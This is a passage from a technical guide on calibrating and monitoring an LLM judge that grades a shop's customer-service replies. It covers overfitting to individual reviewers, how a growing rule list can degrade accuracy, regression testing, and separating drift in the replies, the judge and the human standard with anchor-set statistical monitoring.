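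The fall from seven to five disagreements on completeness is even weaker evidence. Even if the new prompt fixed two verdicts and broke none, the exact *p*-value would be 0.5. Some of the expert's labels may also have been wrong. In two of the original seven cases, the judge marked the answer down for a missing column, and the expert called the answer complete despite mentioning the same missing column in the notes.

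## Testing for overfitting to individual reviewers

When the same reviewer supplies most of the corrections and most of the test labels, a judge can score well on new replies with blind labels even if it has mainly learned that reviewer's taste.

Suppose reviewer A supplies 70% of the labels used to correct the shop's judge, and B and C supply 15% each. A fails any reply that opens with an apology, even if the rest is fine, but B and C don't mind these openings. A tool such as MemAlign might extract from A's reasons the guideline "Replies should not open with an apology." The guideline doesn't record that only A holds this view, so the judge applies it to every reply. When the shop tests the updated judge on fresh replies, A labels most of them and again fails the ones that open with an apology, so the guideline looks like an improvement.

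The judge can also pick up A's habits without a written rule. If its prompt includes five corrections drawn at random from a large store, most of them will be A's in 84% of prompts, and 44% of prompts will contain none from B. If a prompt search maximises agreement with all the labels pooled, a one-point gain in agreement with A outweighs a four-point loss in agreement with B.

### Agreement with each reviewer

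To check for this, the shop needs replies that all three reviewers have labelled:

1. Draw 200 recent replies at random and keep them out of every update.
2. Have A, B and C each label all 200 without seeing the judge's verdicts or one another's.
3. Run the old and new judges on the 200 replies and calculate their agreement with each reviewer separately.
4. For each reviewer, count the verdicts that the update fixed and broke.

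Suppose the new judge changes 40 verdicts, with these results:

| Reviewer | Share of labels | Agreement before | Agreement after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 78% | 90% | 32 | 8 |
| B | 15% | 76% | 74% | 18 | 22 |
| C | 15% | 75% | 72% | 17 | 23 |
| Weighted by share of labels | | 77% | 85% | | |
| Equal weights | | 76% | 79% | | |

If the shop's ordinary test labels come from the three reviewers in the usual proportions, its dashboard will show the pooled figure rising from 77% to 85%. Weighting the reviewers equally reduces the gain to about two points. Even that average doesn't show that the judge now agrees less often with two of the three reviewers.

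Calderon and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an exam on which a language model scores 70 and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model scores higher than the human average of 60, but it outscores only one of the three people. They also warn that a human average can mostly reflect whoever contributed the most labels.

The drops for B and C are small enough to be chance. But A and B disagree about 22 of the 40 changed verdicts, and the judge changed to A's verdict on 18 of those 22. If the update had been equally likely to move the judge towards either reviewer, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. So there is good evidence that the update favoured A over B, but not that it reduced agreement with B.

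### Leaving out one reviewer's corrections

The shop can also test whether one reviewer's corrections teach the judge a standard that the others share:

1. Rebuild the judge from the original version without B's corrections. Deleting B's cases from the current judge isn't enough, because guidelines based on them may remain.
2. Measure the rebuilt judge's agreement with B on the shared replies.
3. Compare this with B's agreement with the original, uncorrected judge.
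4. Repeat for A and C, running each version several times.

Suppose the store holds 280 corrections from A and 60 each from B and C. A judge built without B's corrections agrees with B on 73% of replies, compared with 76% for the original judge, so the corrections from A and C haven't helped it judge as B would. A judge built without A's corrections agrees with A on 82%, up from 78%. This would suggest that A accepts some of what B and C teach, while much of what A teaches reflects A's own preferences, but differences this small on 200 replies are only a hint.

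Leaving out A also removes 70% of the training data. If the resulting judge does badly, the shop should compare it with one built from 120 corrections drawn at random from all three reviewers. The comparison shows how much of the difference comes from having fewer corrections.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) reports an early version of this test on three datasets written by crowdworkers. In CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, five of the 132 workers wrote about 70% of the questions. Telling the model who wrote each item raised accuracy on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could have been due to chance. On OpenBookQA, which has science questions, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%.

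They then trained the model without certain workers' questions and tested it on those questions. In five OpenBookQA tests, each on a different group of five less productive workers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy was lower in only about half of the tests.

A drop could simply mean that those workers wrote harder questions. Geva and colleagues checked this for each dataset's five most productive workers by moving between 10% and 30% of a worker's questions into the training data, while keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, so the questions weren't inherently too hard for the model. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, the third and largest dataset, which suggests that differences in difficulty explained most of the results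 there.

These experiments used BERT, a much older language model, and the workers wrote the questions, so a model could recognise their phrasing. The shop's reviewers only influence the labels and reasons. The shop can still use the same check by adding a few of B's corrections to a judge built without them. If the judge then agrees with B much more often on other replies, B probably applies a different standard. If it doesn't, B may be inconsistent, or the judge may be unable to learn B's standard from so few examples.

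Geva and colleagues recommend using different people for training and test labels. The shop could ask D, a colleague who has never corrected the judge, to label the 200 replies as well. D's labels would be a better test of whether the judge has learned a shared standard, unless D learned the job from A.

### Separating reviewers from difficult replies

Having everyone label everything is expensive. If reviewers label only partly overlapping sets, a statistical model can help to separate the effect of the reviewer from the difficulty of the reply:

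log[*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)] = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + (γ + δⱼ)*v*

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that the judge agrees with reviewer *j* on reply *i*, and *v* is 0 for the old judge and 1 for the new one. The reply effect αᵢ is high for easy replies, and the reviewer effect βⱼ is high for reviewers the old judge often agreed with. The update's average effect is γ, and δⱼ is the additional effect for reviewer *j*. The δ values add up to zero, and a large spread between them means the update helped some reviewers much more than others.

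In the worked example, everyone labelled the same replies, so a rough calculation can leave out the reply effects. The odds of agreement rise 2.5-fold with A and fall by 10% with B and 14% with C. On the model's logarithmic scale, the average effect of the update (γ) is 0.22, and the reviewers' deviations from it (δ) are 0.71 for A, −0.33 for B and −0.38 for C. The average effect is positive only because of A.

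The model needs some replies with labels from more than one reviewer. If reviewer A labels only replies about returns and reviewer B labels only replies about deliveries, the judge may disagree with B because of B's standard or because deliveries are harder, and the model can't separate the two. Labels from three reviewers also aren't enough to estimate how much a fourth would differ.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) traces models of this kind to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene that estimates annotators' reliability from their disagreements, and to later models that added the difficulty of each item. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that most of these models assume annotators' votes are independent once the model has accounted for the true label and similar factors. If B trained C, they may make the same mistakes, and the model would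 treat their agreement as stronger evidence than it is.

### Corrections that depend on whom the shop asks

Recent results on LLM judges show how much the choice of reviewer can matter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had three trained annotators and two LLM judges score customer-service conversations with voice agents. One measure was whether the agent achieved the customer's goal despite speech-recognition errors. The paper compares the judges only with the first annotator, but it also includes the other annotators' average scores.

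In one retail test, the first annotator's average was 0.197, the second's was 0.652, and GPT-5's, calculated from the published ratio, was about 0.30. A team relying on the first annotator would therefore make GPT-5 stricter, while one relying on the second would make it more lenient. In the matching telecom test, GPT-5's average of about 0.28 was almost the same as the second annotator's 0.273 but more than four times the first's 0.061.

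These are averages over about 40 conversations, so similar figures don't show that the judge and an annotator agreed on individual cases. The third annotator's retail scores are also identical in all three of the study's setups, which makes them hard to trust. But some corrections would be the same whichever annotator the team chose, because all three gave much higher scores than either judge on two safety measures in telecom.

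High agreement with one person can also make a judge look better than it is. The label map of van den Burg and colleagues can fit a judge to an individual or to a majority, and they report that the fitted judges exceeded the agreement between people on four of six tasks. Exceeding that agreement doesn't show that a judge has learned a shared standard. In the shop's example, if B agreed with A on only 72% of the shared replies, the judge's 90% agreement with A would be far higher, even though the judge has moved no closer to B or C.

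Models can learn more of a person's style on some tasks than on others. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes models trained to reproduce individual annotators' labels and explanations. The researchers showed DeepSeek V4 Pro each model output beside four people's annotations of the same item and asked which person's annotation it matched. On one dataset, DeepSeek did only moderately better than chance, because the four people often discussed the same evidence. On another, people's habits in scoring and explaining were easier to recognise. The shop might therefore expect more overfitting to reviewers on tone than on refund amounts, where everyone can point to the same policy.

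### Limiting one reviewer's influence

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of corrections from each reviewer. With a cap of 60, the shop would keep 180 corrections and discard 220 of A's, many of which may be useful. Weighting keeps every correction but reduces the influence of A's. If each of A's counts for 60/280, or about 0.21, the three reviewers have equal influence, and the full set has an effective sample size of about 244 corrections.

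Weights are easy to use when training a reward model or scoring candidate prompts. Examples included in a prompt can't be weighted directly, but the shop can get the same effect by picking a reviewer at random and then one of that reviewer's corrections. The drawback is that a careless mistake by B counts almost five times as much as one by A. The shop also has to check guidelines separately, since a single correction from A could still produce a rule that applies everywhere.

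Another option is to weight reviewers by their estimated reliability. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this when training language models on people's preferences between two responses. Their method alternates between estimating the true preference for each pair from the votes and estimating how often each annotator gives each answer when a given preference is true. Training then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree, although the formula never reduces a disputed pair's weight below half.

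The method has to judge reliability from the labels, so a reviewer who often disagrees with the others for good reasons can look much like a careless one. Huang and colleagues assume that each pair has one true preference, but they describe this as a statistical device and don't claim there is always a single correct answer. Calderon and colleagues also allow quality weights in their test, and suggest basing them on sources such as a qualification exam. A reviewer who passes the exam would then keep full weight when disagreeing with the majority.

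The shop can require a second reviewer's support before adopting a written guideline. For the rule about apologies, it could find ten recent replies whose verdicts the rule would change and have B or C label them blind. If B passes nine of them, the rule doesn't reflect a shared standard. The shop should then keep the rule out of the judge's general instructions and stop retrieving the corrections behind it, since they could have the same effect as the rule.

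Suppose that 11 of the 18 changed verdicts on which the judge sided with A against B concern apologies, and C agrees with B on nine of the 11. If the shop removes the rule and only those 11 verdicts change back, the results are:

| | Original judge | With the apology rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with A | 78% | 90% | 84.5% |
| Agreement with B | 76% | 74% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with C | 75% | 72% | 75.5% |
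| Weighted by share of labels | 77% | 85% | 82% |
| Equal weights | 76% | 79% | 80% |

Removing the rule lowers the pooled figure by about three points, so a team watching only that number would keep the rule. Without the rule, the judge agrees with every reviewer at least as often as the original judge did. The shop found the problem by studying these 200 replies, so it needs a fresh shared sample to confirm the result.

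### Separate judges and juries

Some disagreements reflect lasting differences between reviewers, so one shared judge can't satisfy everyone. The shop could keep separate corrections and guidelines for A, B and C, run three judges on each reply, and either take the majority verdict or send split decisions to a person. Running three judges would cost three times as much, and the judges for B and C would have only 60 corrections each to learn from.

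Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed this idea for a much larger group. They used 107,620 social media comments, each with toxicity ratings from five people, drawn from a pool of 17,280 annotators. Their system works as follows:

1. It trains a model to predict how a particular person would rate a comment, using the text, the person's identity in the dataset and characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation.
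2. The team decides who should sit on a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men.
3. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit that description and predicts each one's rating.
4. It averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

On comments not used in training, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The average error was 0.90 for a conventional model that gave one rating per comment and 0.81 for a version given raters' characteristics but not their identities. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about individuals. A separate judge for each demographic group would miss much of the variation between individuals.

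The conventional model was also less accurate for some groups than for others. Its average error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while the jury model's errors were 0.65 and 0.62. When online moderators designed their own juries, their choice of jurors changed 14% of the classifications, though this doesn't show that the new classifications were better.

Gordon and colleagues warn that when their model has little data about a person or group, it may rely too heavily on data from similar annotators and so misrepresent unusual views. The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its judge for C relies mostly on what it learned from A, a vote among the three judges would count A's view twice. The shop can check each judge against fresh labels from the reviewer it is supposed to represent.

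### When one person's view should count for more

Fitting the judge to one person is sometimes the aim, as when it serves a single user. Reviewer A might have written the shop's policy and have the authority to decide how replies should sound. In that case, the rise from 78% to 90% is a success, and the drops for B and C may mean they need clearer guidance.

Calderon and colleagues suggest testing such a judge by comparing it with less expert people. If A is the expert and B agrees with A on 72% of replies, a judge that agrees with A on 90% is a better substitute for A than B is. The test still needs fresh, blind labels from A.

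The opposite problem arises when a reviewer is right but outvoted. Suppose C fails replies that give return instructions only in a picture, because customers who use screen readers can't follow them. A and B don't think of this and pass them. If 3% of replies do this, a judge that passes them all loses three percentage points of agreement with C and one point on the equal-weight average, but none against the majority vote. Requiring a second reviewer's support could also stop the shop from adopting C's rule.

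Omar and colleagues point out that a judge can pass their test overall while failing to match a smaller group, so they propose running the test separately within each group. That requires at least three labels per reply from people in the group, so C alone would not be enough. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to cases that a single annotator flags as a problem.

But the shop doesn't need a statistical test to recognise that C has a good reason. When one reviewer repeatedly objects to the same kind of reply, the other reviewers should read the explanation before the shop averages out the objection. If they accept the explanation, the shop can add the rule to the written criteria and relabel the affected replies.

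## Checking whether a growing prompt still helps

Each rule the shop adopts lengthens its judge's instructions, and a rule that prevents one mistake can cause another. After a year of corrections, the judge might have 60 rules, some that reviewers wrote and some that a tool extracted from their reasons. The shop needs to know whether the latest rules still improve verdicts on new replies, and which rules it could remove.

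### What the judge reads for each verdict

A store of corrections can grow without making the prompt longer. LangSmith and MemAlign include only a few stored cases in the prompt for each verdict, but MemAlign also includes every guideline. Suppose the shop has 400 stored corrections of about 200 words each and 60 guidelines of about 25 words each. The stored cases total 80,000 words, but a prompt with five cases and all the guidelines contains only about 2,500 words of this material.

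A larger store of guidelines gives the judge more to apply at once, while a larger store of cases gives the search more chances to retrieve a misleading one. The shop should therefore record the size of its store and the number of rules and words in each prompt.

### How rules and cases cause errors

Rules can contradict each other. For example, one rule requires replies about damaged goods to offer collection, and another, added months later, forbids asking customers to stay at home for a courier. A reply about a cracked lamp can hardly satisfy both, so the judge's verdict may depend on which rule it applies.

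A rule can also be broader than the correction behind it. The shop's reviewers accepted a reply that refunded a scratched £4 phone case and let the customer keep it. A tool might turn this into the rule "A refund without a return is acceptable for damaged goods", leaving out the price. The judge would then pass a reply that refunds a £90 lamp without asking for it back.

Even sound rules add a small risk of false alarms. If each rule wrongly fails one good reply in a thousand, independently of the others, 20 rules will fail about 2% of good replies (1 − 0.999²⁰), and 60 rules will fail about 6%.

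A growing store of cases can also mislead the judge. If a customer dislikes an undamaged lamp, the search may retrieve the cracked-lamp case because both involve a lamp and a returns form. The judge then has a precedent for failing a good reply, and it may not look further. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that answer questions about data. Agents that normally investigated treated a semantic layer (a prepared description of what the data mean) as the answer and stopped checking. The shop can measure how often its own search retrieves irrelevant cases by logging the cases retrieved for 100 verdicts and having a reviewer mark which were relevant.

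### How many rules a model can follow

Models often miss instructions when given many at once. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) had 15 models write texts under one to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and checked the results with a program. For GPT-5.5, the strongest model, the chance of meeting every constraint fell below half at seven constraints. It fell below half at six for Claude 4.7 Opus and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

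The failures were nearly independent, so small error rates compounded. A model that meets each constraint 95% of the time will meet all ten only about 60% of the time. Planning before writing didn't help, and self-correction or retries delayed the drop by only one or two constraints.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a July preprint, tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models with between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, no model produced a single response that followed them all.

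How many instructions a model can follow reliably can vary with the task, even for the same model. In *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, had to replace certain words in a meaningless text. It could follow about 37 or 38 replacement rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when it had to replace every word.

These were writing and editing tasks. Judging is easier in one respect, because a judge mostly has to notice the two or three rules that matter for a given reply, while a writer has to satisfy all of them. But judges also miss violations. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. An LLM judge rated 65.7% of the answers as following all ten, but only 21.3% passed when a program checked them.

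*RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for judges, found that judges were less accurate when they checked all the criteria in one pass than when they checked each one separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also used separate checks in its main tests, so that an impression of one quality wouldn't affect the verdict on another. At the shop, checking 60 rules separately on 2,000 replies would take 120,000 calls a week. Sorting replies by subject and including only the rules for that subject would take fewer calls, but the judge will lack the right rule whenever a reply is sorted wrongly.

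The number of rules is probably a bigger problem for the shop than the length of its prompt. The models in Eliav's second experiment recalled invented facts almost perfectly until the text reached roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The shop's 2,500-word prompt is only a few thousand tokens long. But applying a rule is harder than recalling a fact, and *The Instruction Gap* (2026) suggests that long retrieved passages can distract a model from its instructions.

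The order of instructions can also matter, though the evidence is mixed. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, had four small models answer four yes-or-no questions about whether each of 49 chatbot responses met regulatory criteria. Changing the order of the questions cut phi4-mini's agreement with the reference answers on data privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%, but left mistral:7b's results unchanged. In Vasileva's tests, a constraint's place in the list made almost no difference. The shop can shuffle its rules a few times and count how many verdicts change beyond the usual variation between runs.

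### When updates and rewrites make things worse

Frequent updates can harm a judge even before its prompt becomes very long. In *Becoming Experienced Judges*, Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tested Learning While Evaluating, a method in which GPT-4.1 judged pairs of answers to questions about images. The model used a general prompt to write instructions for each comparison. After each batch, it criticised its own verdicts and revised the general prompt.

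Batches of four gave the best balance of accuracy and cost. Performance fell with batches of eight because, according to Jwa and colleagues, the model had to take in too much text at once and its revisions became unstable.

Learning from every comparison raised accuracy from 62.9% to 74.5% on one benchmark but lowered it slightly on the other, from 80.8% to 79.9%. A selective version learned only from comparisons where the verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. It kept the original prompt's verdicts on the rest, so the revised prompt couldn't make those worse. This version scored 67.6% on the first benchmark and 83.6% on the second. The feedback came from the model itself, so these results don't show how well a judge would learn from reviewers. They are still a good reason to test updates in small batches.

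Shortening a prompt can also reduce accuracy, because a rewrite can lose details that matter. In one case reported in *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.1 carried out tasks in everyday apps such as email, and a language model repeatedly rewrote the agent's accumulated notes. At step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no notes.

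Zhang and colleagues instead keep the notes as separate entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often the model marked it helpful or harmful. Updates change individual entries, and a similarity search finds duplicates to remove. With this method and labelled training tasks, the agent's average score rose from 42.4% to 59.4%, compared with 46.4% for GEPA.

So a long prompt can be well worth it. Many of these notes were information to consult when needed, such as how to use an app, whereas Vasileva's models had to satisfy every constraint in every text. A judge's rules fall between the two. Feedback quality also mattered. On a task of labelling terms in financial documents, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when the model learned with the correct answers available, but fell to 67.3% without them.

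### How an average hides damage

Dussert also tried adding five labelled examples per criterion to each judge's prompt. Overall agreement rose by between 5.1 and 11.8 points for three of the four judges. For the smallest, qwen3:1.7b, overall agreement fell by only 0.2 points, even though it rose by 43.7 points on prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) and fell by 30 points on human oversight.

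The test had only 44 usable cases, with at most ten per criterion. Dussert puts the uncertainty for a single criterion at close to 30 points either way, so the true drop may be much smaller, but a team that looked only at the overall figure wouldn't know to investigate.

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, found the same pattern outside judging. He tested several additions to the prompts of two small models on three tasks, with 30 cases each. The table shows how many cases Qwen 2.5 7B passed with the original prompt, with generic rules added, and with guidance written to avoid conflicts with the task:

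| Task | Original prompt | Generic rules | Non-conflicting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | 4 | 22 | 25 |
| Answering with citations | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Following instructions | 20 | 17 | 23 |
| Total of 90 | 50 | 48 | 69 |

The generic rules barely changed the total, although the model passed 18 more cases on one task and 17 fewer on another. The non-conflicting guidance did much better overall, but the model still passed five fewer cases on answers with citations, a difference that could be chance. The generic rules slightly improved Llama 3 8B's answers with citations, from 19 to 22, so a team can't assume a prompt change will affect another model the same way.

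Commey ran each case once and wrote the prompts and tests himself, so the exact figures don't mean much beyond this experiment. The totals for each task also show only the net change. A fall from 26 to 9 passing cases means at least 17 broke, but more may have broken while others started to pass.

Editing a judge's written criteria carries a similar risk. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that edits can preserve a judge's benchmark score but shift its verdicts in the domain where a team uses it.

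### Testing whether more rules help

The shop can start by plotting agreement on its development set against the length of the prompt. It takes saved versions of the judge with 10, 20, 40 and 60 rules and runs them all on the same underlying model. It uses 400 labelled replies that none of the versions learned from, 80 of them bad, and also runs its regression set of 180 old mistakes. Suppose these are the results:

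| Rules | Agreement on new replies | Bad replies caught | Good replies passed | Old mistakes still fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 55% | 81% | 40% |
| 20 | 80% | 65% | 84% | 62% |
| 40 | 81% | 75% | 83% | 85% |
| 60 | 80% | 76% | 81% | 99% |

The last 20 rules fixed many old mistakes without improving agreement on new replies. The one-point drop is four replies and could easily be chance. Early rules usually deal with the most common mistakes and leave less for later ones to fix, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the prompt is too long. The shop can test random selections of 20 and 40 rules to separate the effect of having more rules from the effect of which rules came first.

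To find out which rules help or harm, the shop can then run these comparisons on the development set:

1. Remove one rule at a time and list every verdict that changes.
2. Put irrelevant text of the same length in its place, such as a passage about the shop's history.
3. Replace the whole list with a short rewrite of perhaps 20 rules.
4. Run the regression set on any version that does at least as well as the current one.

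The irrelevant text shows whether a rule's content or its length is causing errors. If removing the rule improves the verdicts, and they stay improved with the filler in place, the content was the cause, but if the errors return, it was the length. The length of a single 25-word rule is unlikely to matter, so this comparison is more useful for blocks of 10 or 20 rules. The shop can also test the effect of giving the judge more rules by using rules about products it doesn't sell as filler.

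Before testing a short rewrite, a reviewer should check where it covers each original rule, if at all. If the rewrite does as well on new replies but brings back old mistakes, it has probably lost details that come up too rarely for 400 replies to show. The shop should keep the full list so that it can restore those details.

Removing 60 rules one at a time and running 400 replies three times each time would take 72,000 calls. Removing the rules in blocks of ten first would take 7,200, and the shop can then look more closely at the blocks that make a difference.

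If two rules have the same effect, removing only one changes nothing, so both look useless in these tests even though removing both would do harm. The shop should therefore delete one rule and test again before deleting the next. Also, with 60 separate tests at the usual 5% significance level, about three rules will seem to matter by chance even if none does, so the shop needs to confirm its main findings on replies it didn't use to pick those rules.

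### Using the regression set

Each case in the regression set should list the ID of any rule that came from it, so that reviewers editing a rule can see which cases to check. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases for fixed test sets in general, few enough to run after every change.

If the judge uses retrieval, the shop should block each regression case from retrieving its own stored copy during these tests. Otherwise, deleting a rule could seem harmless even if the judge needs it to grade similar new replies. A separate run with normal retrieval shows whether the complete system still gets the case right.

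Verdicts can vary between runs, so one failure doesn't prove that a mistake has returned. The shop can run each case three times and count it as a regression only if it fails at least twice. When reviewers change a criterion, they need to relabel or retire the regression cases the change affects.

The regression set contains only replies that the judge once got wrong, so it can't show whether a new version misjudges replies that the judge had always got right. A version that passes every regression case therefore still has to do well on the development set.

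### Merging, expiring and deleting rules

Rules that overlap or conflict need editing before anyone tests them. If one rule requires collection for damaged goods and another forbids sending a returns form for breakages, the shop can merge them and check the new rule against the regression cases for both originals. When two rules conflict, reviewers must decide which takes priority and record the decision. In the earlier example, they might require the reply to offer collection at a time the customer chooses.

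Temporary rules should have an end date. Without one, a rule about extended returns at Christmas would still affect verdicts in March. Rules also need review when new products or tasks make them obsolete.

A rule is a good candidate for deletion if removing it doesn't reduce agreement on new replies or bring back old mistakes. But this test undervalues rules about rare problems. Suppose a rule like reviewer C's, against giving return instructions only in a picture, applies to 1% of replies. A random set of 400 would contain about four such replies, too few to show whether the rule helps. The shop should keep such a rule if the reason behind it is sound, and test it on examples collected because the rule applies to them.

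### A decision about one rule

Suppose removing blocks of rules leads the shop to rule 41, "A refund without a return is acceptable for damaged goods". The shop compares the current judge with three alternatives. One has no rule 41, another has filler of the same length in its place, and the third has a narrower rule, "For damaged items under £10, a refund without a return is acceptable". It runs all four on the 400 development replies and the 180 regression cases:

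| Version | Verdicts fixed | Verdicts broken | Agreement | Old mistakes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current judge | – | – | 80% | 2 |
| Without rule 41 | 9 | 3 | 81.5% | 6 |
| Filler in its place | 9 | 4 | 81.3% | 6 |
| Narrower rule | 10 | 1 | 82.3% | 2 |

Replacing the rule with filler gives almost the same result as deleting it, so the rule's content causes the trouble, not its length. Without the rule, the judge stops passing nine replies that give away expensive goods, but it fails three good replies about cheap goods. The four additional old mistakes also involve cheap goods.

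An exact paired test gives a *p*-value of about 0.15, so the gain from deleting the rule could be chance. If these were the only two options, the shop would still have reason to delete it. At 2,000 replies a week, keeping the rule would let about 45 more bad replies go straight to customers. Deleting it would instead send about 15 good replies for an unnecessary rewrite, and the person doing the rewriting could spot the mistake.

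The narrower rule is better than either. It keeps the exception the reviewers intended and brings back no additional old mistakes, and comparing it with the current judge gives a *p*-value of about 0.01. That value is too low if the shop chose the rule or its wording after reading the same 400 replies. The shop should therefore delete the current rule 41, provisionally use the narrower version instead, and test it on new replies about damaged goods, including enough cheap items to show whether the exception works.

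## Telling apart changes in the outputs, the evaluator and the human standard

The judge's agreement with the reviewers can fall even if the shop stops editing the judge's rules. Suppose agreement was 84% on an audit sample of 200 replies in March and 75% on another 200 in September. The replies may have changed, because the assistant writes differently or because customers ask about different things (a task change). The judge may score the same reply differently, perhaps because the provider has updated the underlying model (an evaluator change). Or the reviewers may judge the same reply differently (a change of standard), for example because grading has changed their criteria (criteria drift).

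If the shop mistakes one cause for another, it might withdraw a good version of its assistant when the judge has only become stricter, or leave a worse version running because it wrongly blames the judge.

The share of replies that the judge passes can fall for the same reasons. But that share is calculated without the reviewers' labels, so a stricter human standard lowers it only once the judge has learned from the reviewers' corrections.

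### One comparison for each cause

| What may have changed | What the shop keeps the same | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| The replies | Judge version and human standard | Old and new replies |
| The judge | Replies and labels | Old and new judge versions |
| The human standard | Replies | Old and new blind labels |

The shop kept its March replies, labels and verdicts, so it can change one thing at a time:

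1. It runs the September judge on the March replies and compares the verdicts with the March labels.
2. The same reviewers relabel the March replies without seeing their old labels, and the shop compares the September judge with the new labels.
3. It compares that figure with the September audit, which has the same judge and the same standard but new replies.

Suppose these are the results:

| Replies | Judge | Labels | Agreement |
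|---|---|---|---|
| March | March | March | 84% |
| March | September | March | 82% |
| March | September | September | 77% |
| September | September | September | 75% |

Two points of the fall come from the judge, five from the reviewers' standard and two from the replies. The estimate for the replies is the least certain because it compares two different sets of replies. Its standard error is about 4.3 points, so the shop can't tell whether the replies have become harder to judge.

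The split can also depend on the order of the steps, since the judge's and the reviewers' verdicts may have changed on the same replies. If both changed in the same direction, agreement might not move, so these comparisons are worth running occasionally even when the dashboard shows steady agreement.

If the shop can still run the March judge, it should try both versions on the September replies too, because a change in the judge may affect only new kinds of reply. Suppliers sometimes withdraw old models, and then the saved verdicts are the only record of how the old judge behaved.

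A newer judge isn't necessarily better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the outputs fixed and changed the judge, using four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax's model. In 18 paired comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two gains remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before, and the differences in accuracy were at most 2.2 points.

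The evaluator also includes the prompt and the code that reads the model's answer. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports that small edits to a judge's prompt can change the conclusions a team draws from the same saved outputs. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, judges debated which of two answers was better, and the code counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. The code didn't record how often this happened, so Yang and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the experiment's large shifts came from the debate. The shop should therefore log the model version, the prompt, the raw answer and whether the code could read it.

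### Watching the judge with fixed replies

The full set of comparisons takes too much work to repeat every day. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a way to check continuously for one of the three causes, an evaluator change, using an anchor set:

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside the anchors and their labels, and never changes either.
2. The current judge scores every anchor, and the team records the average gap between its scores and the human labels. This is the baseline.
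3. At regular intervals during normal use, the judge scores one anchor again, drawn at random.
4. A running total measures the evidence that the gap has moved away from the baseline, and an alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold.

The anchors contain only old replies, so a worse assistant or an increase in unusual questions can't affect them. If the gap on the anchors changes by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed.

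Li puts both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and rescales the gap so that it also lies between 0 and 1:

*g* = (*y* − *h* + 1) / 2

*y* is the judge's score and *h* is the human label. For the shop, 1 means "acceptable" and 0 means "not acceptable". The rescaled gap is 0.5 when the score matches the label, 1 when the judge passes a reply that people failed, and 0 when the judge fails a reply that people passed. A judge that makes both mistakes equally often has a baseline of 0.5.

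### How the evidence adds up

Each time the judge scores an anchor again, Li multiplies the evidence so far by

*e* = 1 + *λ*(*g* − *q*₀)

where *q*₀ is the baseline and *λ* is the size of a bet that the judge has become more lenient. A second running total uses *q*₀ − *g* in place of *g* − *q*₀ and bets that the judge has become stricter. Both totals start at 1. The method sets each bet using only the gaps it has already observed.

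The totals behave like a gambler's money. If the judge hasn't changed, the gap equals the baseline on average, so the bets are fair. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one in 40 chance of ever holding £40. Statisticians call such a running total an e-process. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) explain in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* that the limit on its growth, known as Ville's inequality, applies no matter when or how often anyone looks at the total.

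The alarm threshold is 2*R*/*α*, where *R* is the number of criteria the judge scores and *α* is the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. The formula includes a 2 because each criterion has two running totals. With one criterion and an *α* of 0.05, the threshold is 2/0.05 = 40. Each total has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching it by luck, so the chance that either does is at most 5%.

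Suppose the shop's baseline is 0.5, and after a silent update to the underlying model the gap is 0.6. With a bet of 0.5, each anchor multiplies the evidence of leniency by

1 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 1.05

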